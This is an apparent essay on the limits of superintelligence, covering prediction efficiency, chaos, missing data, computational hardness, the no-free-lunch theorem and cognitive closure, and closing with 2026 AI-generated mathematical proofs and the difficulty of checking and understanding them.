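The second premise can fail here. Suppose a doctor knows a single rule for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. A larger mind knows the doctor's rule and 100 worthless ones, each right half the time by chance. It tests them all on five past cases and uses the one with the best record, choosing at random if several are tied. The doctor's rule has only a 33 per cent chance of getting all five cases right, but there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one worthless rule will. The larger mind therefore picks the doctor's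 rule only about one time in ten. The rest of the time it uses a worthless rule and is right only half the time, while the doctor is right 80 per cent of the time.

With 50 past cases, the doctor's rule would have the best record about 96 per cent of the time. The larger mind therefore risks choosing a worse rule mainly when it has few past cases and little other information about which rule to use. If it had reason to trust the doctor, it could use her rule without testing it against the others. A larger mind could do at least as well as a smaller one, but doing so in practice takes good judgement about methods.

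### Errors that people could predict

A powerful mind would sometimes be wrong, but people might not be able to predict how. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, calls an agent efficient relative to a person, within some domain, if the agent never makes a real error that the person could systematically predict. Epistemic efficiency means that the person can't predict which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. Instrumental efficiency means that the agent's plans serve its own goals at least as well as the best plan the person can think of.

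Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligence that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. It may not know the exact number, but people shouldn't think they can predict that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high. If some line of thought led them to that conclusion, the superintelligence could follow it too and lower its estimate. The argument has three premises:

1. A person who can predict that a mind's estimate will be too high or too low must have some line of thought that leads to this conclusion.
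2. A powerful enough mind can follow the same line of thought.
3. It will correct any bias that it finds in itself.
4. So nobody can predict which way its estimates will be wrong.

Yudkowsky compares a more powerful mind to the stock market. Prices can turn out to be badly wrong, but he thinks nobody can reliably predict 10 per cent changes in the share prices of large American companies over a month. Anyone who could would trade on the prediction until the price moved and the opportunity disappeared.

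In chess, if a strong program makes a move that looks like a blunder, an ordinary player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Yudkowsky did not think this was yet true for the best human players, given hours to think, when they faced the programs of the time. Similarly, we shouldn't predict that a superintelligence will follow a certain plan if we can easily think of one that would serve its goals better.

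The second premise is only about reasoning, so it does not cover cases where a person has evidence the system lacks. The doctor who sees her patient wince may be able to predict that a system working only from the record will underestimate the chance of a clot. Yudkowsky's comparison with the stock market has the same limit because it concerns people who use public information.

The third premise requires that whatever part of a mind knows about an error can also correct it. Companies often don't meet this requirement. Yudkowsky points out that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires a bad chief executive or abandons another mistake that many investors had recognised for years. The mistake persisted because those investors had no way to profit by correcting it themselves. He concludes that companies are not efficient and therefore not superintelligences. But a superintelligence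 made up of many smaller minds might have the same problem if the members who noticed an error could not change the group's decision.

Some existing systems make errors that people can predict very well. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) discuss ways of altering a picture so that people see no difference but an image classifier consistently mislabels it. Whoever alters the picture can predict the error, even if the classifier is highly accurate on ordinary photographs. This shows that high accuracy is not enough for efficiency, though it isn't a direct counterexample to Yudkowsky, whose argument concerns minds that can reason about their own mistakes.

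A commenter on Arbital tried to derive efficiency from the definition of superintelligence. The commenter argued that predicting the remaining errors in a superintelligence's estimates is itself a task, and that a superintelligence is better than people at every task, so it would find any bias before they did. But Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in virtually all domains, so a mind could meet it and still be poor at noticing certain errors of its own.

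### Can any mind be unbeatable?

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, offers a proof that, under certain conditions, no AI can be superhuman in a strict sense. To count as superhuman, an AI must outperform a human player in at least one game and never be outperformed by the human in any game. Experts must also never judge its play to be below average. The proof makes three assumptions about the human player:

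- Access: the human can read the AI's program at any time, and so knows its strategy.
- Rationality: the human always makes the best reply to that strategy.
- Freedom of the mind: the AI cannot copy the human's brain or otherwise predict what the human will do.

The proof uses the centipede game. In a ten-turn version, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. Whoever stops on turn *t* gets *t* + 1 points, and the other player gets *t* − 1. If nobody stops, the player who moved last gets 10 points and the other gets 12. The last player therefore does better by stopping, for 11 points instead of 10. Knowing this, the other player should stop on turn 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the first player stops on turn 1 and gets 2 points, while the other gets nothing.

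In experiments with long games of this kind, hardly anyone stops on the first turn, and people who continue usually earn much more. An AI that stopped at once would therefore do worse than the average human and would not count as superhuman. But if it continues, the human can look up when it plans to stop. If it plans to stop on turn 6, the human stops on turn 5 and wins 6 points to 4. The AI can't guard against this because it can't predict the human's choice. The players then swap places, and the human can do the same again.

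Ismail acknowledges that the proof fails if any one of the three assumptions is dropped. Much of the result depends on access, which gives the human complete knowledge of the AI's plans, while freedom of the mind prevents the AI from knowing the human's. Rationality is also a strong assumption outside simple games. A person with the full code of a chess program would still have to find the best reply to it, which could mean searching an enormous number of positions.

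An AI can lose a contest in this sense without choosing badly. If it loses by 6 points to 4, it still gets at least twice as much as it would have if either player had stopped on the first turn. So Ismail's result is a reason to doubt that any mind could be unbeatable at every game, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require that.

### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

The idea of a more powerful mind suggests that minds can be ranked by intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

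Which of two minds is more intelligent can depend on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose a medical system scores 95 for reading scans, 90 for recalling research and 40 for judging by eye how ill a patient is. A doctor scores 80, 70 and 85. If the three skills count equally, the doctor has the higher average, by 78 to 75. If scans count double, the system is ahead by 80 to 79.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that human ability is a poor standard for general intelligence. People are good at learning languages but bad at abstract logic, and a dolphin could just as fairly call us unintelligent because we can't communicate by echolocation. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities far beyond ours with errors few people would make. They expect this pattern to continue as long as machines are built differently from us, so they doubt that any machine will surpass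 people at virtually everything.

Griffiths likewise points out in his 2026 interview that a system can solve one problem very well and then fail badly at a very similar one. In an interview with Alex Arnold, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane argues against the usual notion of intelligence.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares minds domain by domain, so it doesn't need a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead base their doubts about superintelligence on differences in design and on limits in machines' data and training. These are good reasons to expect uneven abilities in machines like today's, but weaker reasons to expect them in every possible machine. The writers Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel go further and argue that gains in some abilities require losses in others.

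The objection is more damaging to anyone who infers good judgement in one area from success in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities, even if such scores correlate with other abilities in people. They also warn against the opposite mistake of treating one absurd error as proof that a system lacks general intelligence. Optical illusions fool people, but we don't conclude from this that people are unintelligent.

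For many purposes it doesn't matter whether a machine is better than people at everything. If the question is whether a patient has a clot, the system only has to be better at diagnosing clots. Another commenter on Arbital makes this point about AI in general, and says that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes fundamentally when a system becomes "smarter in every way". The commenter sees complete superiority as a fundamental threshold only for how hard it would be for people to do anything useful. In a reply, a defender of the idea of efficiency grants that it is often a stronger assumption than people need for their conclusions.

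## How much better than people could any mind be?

However powerful a mind is, it can outdo people at a task only by as much as the task's headroom, which is the gap between how well people do it and the best that any mind could do. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two ways for this gap to be small. People may already do the task almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or the task may be one that no mind can do very well.

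People can still fall short of the best possible performance, even when that is low. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The best strategy is to call heads on every throw, which is right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who calls heads on a random 60 per cent of throws, to match the coin, is right only 52 per cent of the time, 8 percentage points below the best possible.

Chess can be played far better than any person plays it, though this was hard to see before computers could play, when the best players could be compared only with other people. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. Gwern Branwen calculates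 in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the best program of 2016 would have taken about 94 per cent of the points against Carlsen at his peak, based on their ratings.

People who expect much less room for improvement over humans in other areas usually cite chaos, missing data, the difficulty of certain computations, or a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object. If it could also analyse all this data, he wrote, it would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson reply that a mind that knows the present only approximately often can't predict the future even approximately, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system.

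Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Halving the error in the initial measurements then buys two more days before the forecast gets equally bad. In general:

extra days of forecast = doubling time × log₂(improvement in measurement)

Measurements a million times finer would halve the error about 20 times, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and so extend the prediction by about 40 days. Another 40 days would require measurements a million times finer still.

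Even 40 days is too high an estimate, because the formula uses one doubling rate for errors of every size, and in the atmosphere small errors grow faster. A mistake about a single cloud can double within hours, while a mistake about the position of a large storm takes days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added 5 days and each later one added half as much as the last, measurements a million times finer would add just under 10 days, and no further improvement would bring the total to 10.

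According to Heninger and Johnson, after about 10 days weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the place's past climate. Better instruments and more computing power can extend this limit a little. But quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it affects things we can see.

A powerful mind could still learn a lot about chaotic systems. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next June, but anyone can work out from past records how often it rains there in June. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could be better than we are at finding such statistics, and might notice patterns we have missed. In some systems, though, the statistics change unpredictably.

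Human brains may be partly chaotic. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some circumstances, but nobody knows how much this affects a person's behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. This protection may be weak, since influencing people doesn't always require detailed predictions. A shopkeeper can be confident that a sale will bring in more customers without knowing who will come.

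Chaos also matters much less for judgements about the present. The breathless patient either already has a clot in her lung or doesn't, so the doctor or the system can diagnose her without making a forecast in which small errors grow over days.

### Missing data

A lack of the right data can also sharply limit how well any mind could answer a question about the present. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss data problems of this kind that don't shrink as a sample grows.

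Suppose a hospital gives a drug to half its patients, and 60 per cent of those who take it recover. How many would recover if everyone took it? Out of every 100 patients, 50 took the drug and 30 of them recovered. Nobody observed how the other 50 would have done on the drug. If none of them would have recovered, the answer is 30 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 80 per cent. In general:

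lowest possible rate = share treated × recovery rate among the treated

highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share not treated

Records from a million more patients at the same hospital would not narrow the range, because half of them wouldn't have taken the drug either. A superintelligence that had only these figures and assumed nothing else would also have to answer "between 30 and 80 per cent".

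The figures may not even show whether the drug helps. If 40 per cent of the untreated patients recovered, then between 20 and 70 per cent of all patients would recover without the drug. Giving it to everyone instead of no one could raise the recovery rate by up to 60 percentage points or lower it by up to 40.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If the hospital chose whom to treat at random, the untreated patients would probably have done about as well on the drug as the treated ones did, so the answer is about 60 per cent. But doctors may have given the drug to the patients they expected to benefit most. A more cautious assumption is that the untreated patients' recovery rate on the drug would have been within 10 percentage points of 60 per cent, which puts the overall rate between 55 and 65 per cent. Stronger assumptions give a more precise conclusion but less reason to believe it, a trade-off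 Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Election polls are an extreme case. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted responded. Without any assumptions about how the rest would have answered, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that current kinds of AI will handle missing data better than people do. The published machine-learning methods they found mostly fill the gaps by assuming the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They worry that very large data sets will make people think the problem has gone away. They don't rule out that a different sort of AI could one day find an approach no human would think of.

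The calculation sets a firm limit on what anyone can conclude from those figures alone, but doctors usually know more. They may know how the drug works and why each patient did or didn't get it. A more powerful mind might know more about both, and so have good reason to make an assumption that would be only a guess for us. It could also propose a trial that assigns the drug at random. If 5 per cent of the patients given the drug then dropped out before anyone recorded their results, the range would be only 5 percentage points wide, apart from sampling error.

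Sometimes a decision can't wait for a trial. Suppose the hospital must choose between the drug, which would cure between 30 and 80 per cent of patients, and an older treatment known to cure 45 per cent. Under the maximin rule, it picks the option with the best worst case, which is the older treatment. Under the minimax regret rule, it picks the option that limits how much it could lose by choosing wrongly. The drug could cure at most 15 percentage points fewer patients than the older treatment, while the older treatment could cure up to 35 points fewer than the drug, so the hospital picks the drug. Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theorists have not agreed on which rule is best. Both rules are trivial to calculate here, so more computing power would not settle which to use.

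### Hard computations

A mind can have all the data it needs and still be unable to work out the answer. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. If an exact method takes twice as long for each extra city, a computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

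Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast here if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no mind can have a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a list of cities. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that this would apply even to a superintelligence, but says such results have no practical bearing on how capable AI or people can be, because they mainly concern fully general methods.

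The technology writer Ramez Naam has used computational difficulty to argue against an intelligence explosion. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs a general argument of this kind. According to this argument, most important tasks are computationally hard, so even the best mind can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals can. Doing so brings only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

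Branwen disputes almost every step. Proofs of hardness usually concern the worst cases, and the cases that come up in practice are often much easier. Programs have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. People also rarely need a perfect answer. By 2007 a program had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible, which is less than half a kilometre on a journey of 1,000 kilometres.

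Minds that face the same hard problem can also differ greatly in speed and skill. Branwen quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not fast methods for NP-hard problems. Go is computationally harder than many of the problems in the argument, and programs already play it far better than people.

Small advantages can have large effects. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who earns 8 per cent a year instead of 7 will have about a third more money after 30 years. A chess player who wins 94 per cent of games and loses the rest will win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

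Some evidence suggests that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. But how much these gains matter depends on the measure. In chess, every 400 points added to a player's rating multiplies the ratio of their expected score to their opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating soon makes a contest hopeless for the weaker side.

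lazygraduatestudent, a commenter on Branwen's essay who studies complexity theory, accepts these objections in general but thinks that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that AI may never be able to predict chaotic systems very well. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, thinks computational complexity is still a better guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence. Complexity can be a good guide to a particular problem if we know how exact the answer has to be and which cases are likely to come up, but we can't use it to work out how far people are from the best possible performance across all the problems they care about.

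### The no-free-lunch theorem

The limits above apply to particular tasks. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to limit minds in general. Imagine a finite number of places to search, each of which holds one of a finite number of values. Consider every possible way of assigning values to places, and count them all equally. The theorem says that any two search methods that never look in the same place twice will do equally well on average. In symbols:

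Σ P(*d* given *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ P(*d* given *f*, *m*, *B*)

*A* and *B* are the two methods, *m* is the number of places each has searched, and *d* is any list of values they might have found. Both sums run over every possible assignment *f*.

If each of three drawers may or may not contain a coin, there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever method a searcher uses, the first drawer opened contains a coin in four of the eight, and at least one of the first two does in six, even if the searcher uses what was in the first drawer to choose the second.

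Similarly, a learner beats chance only when its inductive bias suits the world it lives in. Suppose it has been dry for ten days. The eleven-day record can end with either another dry day or rain. If both are equally likely, a forecaster who expects another dry day will do no better than one who expects rain.

Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel argue that minds face similar trade-offs in practice. Kelly (2017) appeals to the engineering maxim "You cannot optimize every dimension." He compares a mind that tries to do everything to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well. He also asks why people assume the limit of intelligence is far above us, when we might already be at or near it.

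Hoel's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* (2017) compares a superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other species in every environment. That organism would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survive hardships better than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can describe such a creature, but evolution could never produce it, because changes that help in one environment tend to hurt in others. Hoel thinks intelligence involves similar trade-offs, so a general mind would lose to specialists at each task.

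Hoel recognises that the theorem counts every possible world equally, however unlikely, and relies instead on a looser principle that every gain brings a loss somewhere. This is wise, since nearly all the worlds in the theorem's average are patternless. A machine in our world could be worse than people at predicting patternless worlds without being at a disadvantage.

Even if every mind faces trade-offs, people may be far from the point where getting better at one task requires getting worse at another. One reader replied to Hoel that the theorem doesn't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Suppose skill at a task depends on how much computing power a mind devotes to it. A person with 10 units might devote 5 to chess and 5 to medicine, while a machine with 1,000 units devotes 500 to each. The machine would beat the person at both, even though it can't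 improve at one without getting worse at the other and would lose at chess to a machine that devoted all 1,000 units to it.

Kelly and Hoel therefore need evidence that people are already close to the limit. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura argues that the evidence suggests they are not. Human brains had to run on little energy, avoid overheating and fit through the birth canal. Evolution also selected for reproduction, often through success in social groups, rather than for good general reasoning. An engineer could drop many of these requirements and use the resources for thinking.

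Kaura adds that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others too. If most of us were at the limit, we would expect people with better memories to usually have worse attention. Hoel mentions savants, whose extraordinary abilities often come with serious difficulties, but savants are rare, and some have no obvious difficulties. These correlations show that most people could be better at several things at once, but not how much better a machine could be. The case that a mind could be much better than ours rests more on the brain's biological constraints, and on games such as chess, which machines already play far better than we do.

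Kaura also suggests that a machine could avoid some trade-offs by switching between ways of thinking. If a better memory made it less creative, it could turn part of its memory off while it looked for new ideas.

More recently, Goldfeder and colleagues have argued that a mind with finite energy can't be good at everything computable, because spreading the energy over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a related exchange between LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from, but says it can still be general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Neither position rules out a machine that is better than people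 at everything people do, which is a finite list. Hoel has since written that single systems now do well at many tasks, and that he expects AI as general as a human in his lifetime, though not a true superintelligence.

### Gathering data and changing the situation

A low ceiling on performance at a task can reduce a more powerful mind's lead over people to almost nothing, but it can't put people ahead. If no mind can forecast the weather a year in advance, for example, then people can't either. Some writers also expect low ceilings on predicting world politics and on persuasion, but only measurement can settle whether they're right.

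The limit on how well a mind can perform also depends on what it is allowed to do. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on end will fall, because tiny movements grow too quickly. But a person can keep it upright for a long time by moving their hand to correct it. Branwen cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Control needs quick feedback and enough force, so a broom is easier to control than a hurricane.

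Changing the task can also make up for a lack of skill. Branwen's example is warehouse robots that navigate worse than people. Their owners can put barcodes on the floor so that the robots always know where they are. Similarly, a hospital that can't predict which patients will develop clots after surgery may be able to give preventive treatment to everyone at risk.

Kelly objects that acting on the world takes time, so a faster mind would still have to wait for the doctor's laboratory results. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Experiments on how cells age can take months or years, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

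Intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely explanations for a disease, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes-or-no result. A researcher who tests one explanation at a time needs about 43 years on average. A researcher who can design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations needs ten months. If the experiments must run one after another, even a superintelligence could not reliably find the right explanation in less than ten months.

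## Could a superintelligence understand things that people never could?

Chaos and missing data limit every mind, but some truths might be beyond people and still within reach of a different kind of mind. The philosopher Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is closed to a truth if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that truth. Rats may be closed to truths that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to truths that we can grasp.

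The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people have the right sort of mind to solve, from mysteries, which they don't. One of his examples is a maze that is solved by turning at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). Rats can learn many mazes, but practice won't help them with this one, because they can't form the concept of a prime number.

Chomsky thinks our limits have the same source as our abilities. Inborn assumptions let a child learn a language from a few years of speech, and a mind with such assumptions will be bad at learning whatever doesn't fit them. This makes some limits likely, but a mind can be bad at learning something and still learn it. Students learn formal logic from textbooks, for example, though nobody picks it up the way a toddler picks up Spanish.

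McGinn's own candidate for something people could never understand is how the brain produces consciousness. We can observe only our experiences through introspection and only neurons through a brain scanner. McGinn argues that neither method could give us the concept that connects the two, so the explanation could be quite ordinary and still be beyond us.

The main argument for closure in general comes from other animals:

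1. Every other species is unable to grasp some truths.
2. The human brain evolved as theirs did, under pressure to survive and reproduce.
3. So there are probably truths that people are unable to grasp.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't even understand the questions of physics, so they aren't baffled by them, whereas we understand the question about consciousness perfectly well. This is a good reply to anyone who offers a particular unsolved question as an example of closure, but it doesn't help with questions that we are unable to ask.

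### Ideas as basic as a question

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) points out that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't even form the idea of a question, let alone answer one about physics. He asks whether understanding reality might take other ideas, just as basic, that human brains will never form.

One of Wolpert's arguments applies Laplace's rule of succession to the comparison with animals. If all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the rule gives the next case a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of having it too. Suppose a billion other species have existed, and all lacked the abilities needed to understand the whole of reality. Then the chance that we have those abilities is about one in a billion. Wolpert calls this argument crude, and the same reasoning can give wrong answers. No other species can do long division, so someone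 who knew nothing else about people would conclude that we almost certainly can't do it either.

Wolpert also argues that because brains use a lot of energy for their weight, natural selection should have left us with little more mental ability than our ancestors needed on the savanna. If understanding some part of physics takes an ability that didn't help them there, we probably lack it. People have discovered a lot of physics, which seems to count against this argument. Wolpert answers that writing, computers and other tools have greatly enlarged the abilities we started with, but may not have added any new kind of ability. The progress from hunting to particle physics seems enormous to us, but it might be tiny compared with what remains to be understood.

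Wolpert's most original argument is that the form of human mathematics may limit what it can describe. Every proof that people have written is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, just as "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols. Human speech has the same form, and Wolpert thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if a form suited to everyday conversation also suited the whole of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in terms of scent trails might have a complete theory of everything ants can detect, but it would have no way to notice what the theory left out.

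Finite strings can describe things that are not finite strings, though. "The counting numbers never end" is a short sentence about something infinite, and logicians have studied systems whose sentences are infinitely long. Wolpert replies that logicians study these systems using ordinary finite sentences, which only refer to infinite things. It isn't clear what more a mind would have to do to count as understanding them.

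The argument also gives little reason to think a superintelligence would have an advantage. A digital computer works with finite strings too, made of 0s and 1s. If the form of our mathematics keeps us from understanding most of reality, any digital machine that reasons in the same form would have the same limit. Wolpert considers computers more powerful than Turing's theory allows, but nobody knows whether such machines are possible. Otherwise, he expects help from our evolutionary or artificial descendants, and suggests that we ask them the question.

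### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are universal explainers, which means that they can understand anything that any mind can. His case depends partly on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could do the work of any other machine of its kind, given the right instructions and enough tape to write on. In 1985 Deutsch argued that a universal computer of a quantum kind could simulate any finite physical system as closely as one likes. Put simply, the argument is:

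1. Any mind is a physical system, so a universal computer could simulate it.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out every step that a universal computer can.
3. So a person could carry out all the thinking that a superintelligence does.
4. So a person could understand whatever a superintelligence understands.

If this is right, a superintelligence could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we can add to both by building machines.

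History gives Deutsch some support. Multiplying XLVII by LXVIII is hard, but a ten-year-old with a brain no better than a Roman's can multiply 47 by 68, because somebody invented a notation in which a digit's position determines its value. It took two of the best minds of the seventeenth century to discover calculus, and teenagers now learn it at school. Writing and journals let each generation start from the best ideas of the last. If people had a fixed ceiling on what they could understand, we might expect progress to slow as they approached it, but four centuries of physics show no obvious sign of that.

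The weak step is from 3 to 4. Suppose a superintelligence takes one second and 10¹⁵ operations to see why a certain drug works. A person who copied those operations with a pencil, one per second, would need about 32 million years. Even someone who lived that long would only ever know which symbol to write next. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a man who follows rules for answering Chinese questions without knowing any Chinese. Some philosophers reply that the man and his rulebook together understand Chinese. They may, but the man himself still doesn't, and the person with the pencil wouldn't understand why the drug works.

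Computational universality is also too common to show much about what a system can understand. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. With a large enough grid and the right starting pattern, it can carry out any computation, but people don't generally infer from this that the grid could come to understand quantum theory.

Deutsch thinks people understand things by creating explanations, which other animals can't do, rather than by copying out computations. A good explanation can replace a vast calculation with a few ideas that a person can hold in mind. But then the argument depends mostly on human creativity, and there is no theorem about how far that creativity reaches.

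There isn't always a short explanation to find. If we could calculate an upper limit on the length of a mathematical statement's shortest proof from the length of the statement, a program could settle whether any statement has a proof by trying everything up to that limit. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can settle this in general. So some fairly short statements have proofs, but only extremely long ones, and a mind that can take in longer proofs can follow more of them. Kurt Gödel pointed out in the same year that stronger starting assumptions can make some proofs far shorter, so a new idea can sometimes make up for a limited ability to follow long proofs. Such ideas don't always come quickly. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Two decades later other mathematicians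 had reduced the number to 633, still too many to work through comfortably by hand.

### Having an answer, checking it and understanding it

The first 100 odd numbers, from 1 to 199, add up to 10,000. A person can learn this by reading it and check it by doing the addition. They can understand it by picturing the numbers as dots. Placing 3 dots around two sides of a single dot makes a 2 by 2 square. Another 5 dots make a 3 by 3 square, and 7 more make a 4 by 4. Each odd number is exactly the number of dots it takes to make the next square, so the first 100 odd numbers make a square with 100 dots on each side. A person who sees this knows at once that the first 101 odd numbers add up to 101 × 101, and that the method won't work in the same way for even numbers.

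In the autumn of 2026 mathematicians received many answers from AI systems, often with machine-checked proofs but little understanding. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, mostly by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a Czech report, says the release included 16 problems on which Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal winner, had worked for years.

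Many of the manuscripts came with a second version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof breaks the argument into steps small enough for a short program, called the kernel, to check each one against the rules of logic. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had such a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running column on mathematics and AI, puts the share at about a third of the results announced. Mathematicians soon found mistakes in the manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right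 or repairable, but he was most worried about the majority that had no formal proof.

With a Lean proof, people only need to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally types "every even number between 2 and 100". Lean will accept a correct proof of this easy fact, which brings the original problem no closer to a solution. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

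The written proof can also differ from the one the computer checked. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the flow of fluids, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's group at Cambridge, which found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but a mathematician who struggled through the paper would be studying a different argument from the one Lean verified.

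Some experts couldn't even get that far. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the October manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Hector Pasten, a Chilean number theorist, was more positive, noticing that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than usual.

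### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It is perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Using kernels (the programs that check proofs) written in several programming languages helps guard against bugs, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others too.

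According to Torres's *No. 035* (2026), the checkers had to establish that the formal statement matched the informal one, that the code ran, that it proved the stated theorem, and that it did not depend on a bug in the kernel. These checks don't explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet," the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

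Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours every day would need about 97 years to finish the code. People may still be able to understand the proof, because much of its length may be padding and mathematicians have had very little time to study it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge puts a written version at about 60,000 pages and expects most of it to be unnecessary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres summarises, expects that it will take years to distil the ideas.

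Extracting those ideas matters because they are much of the reason for wanting a proof, since hardly anyone doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Terence Tao said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

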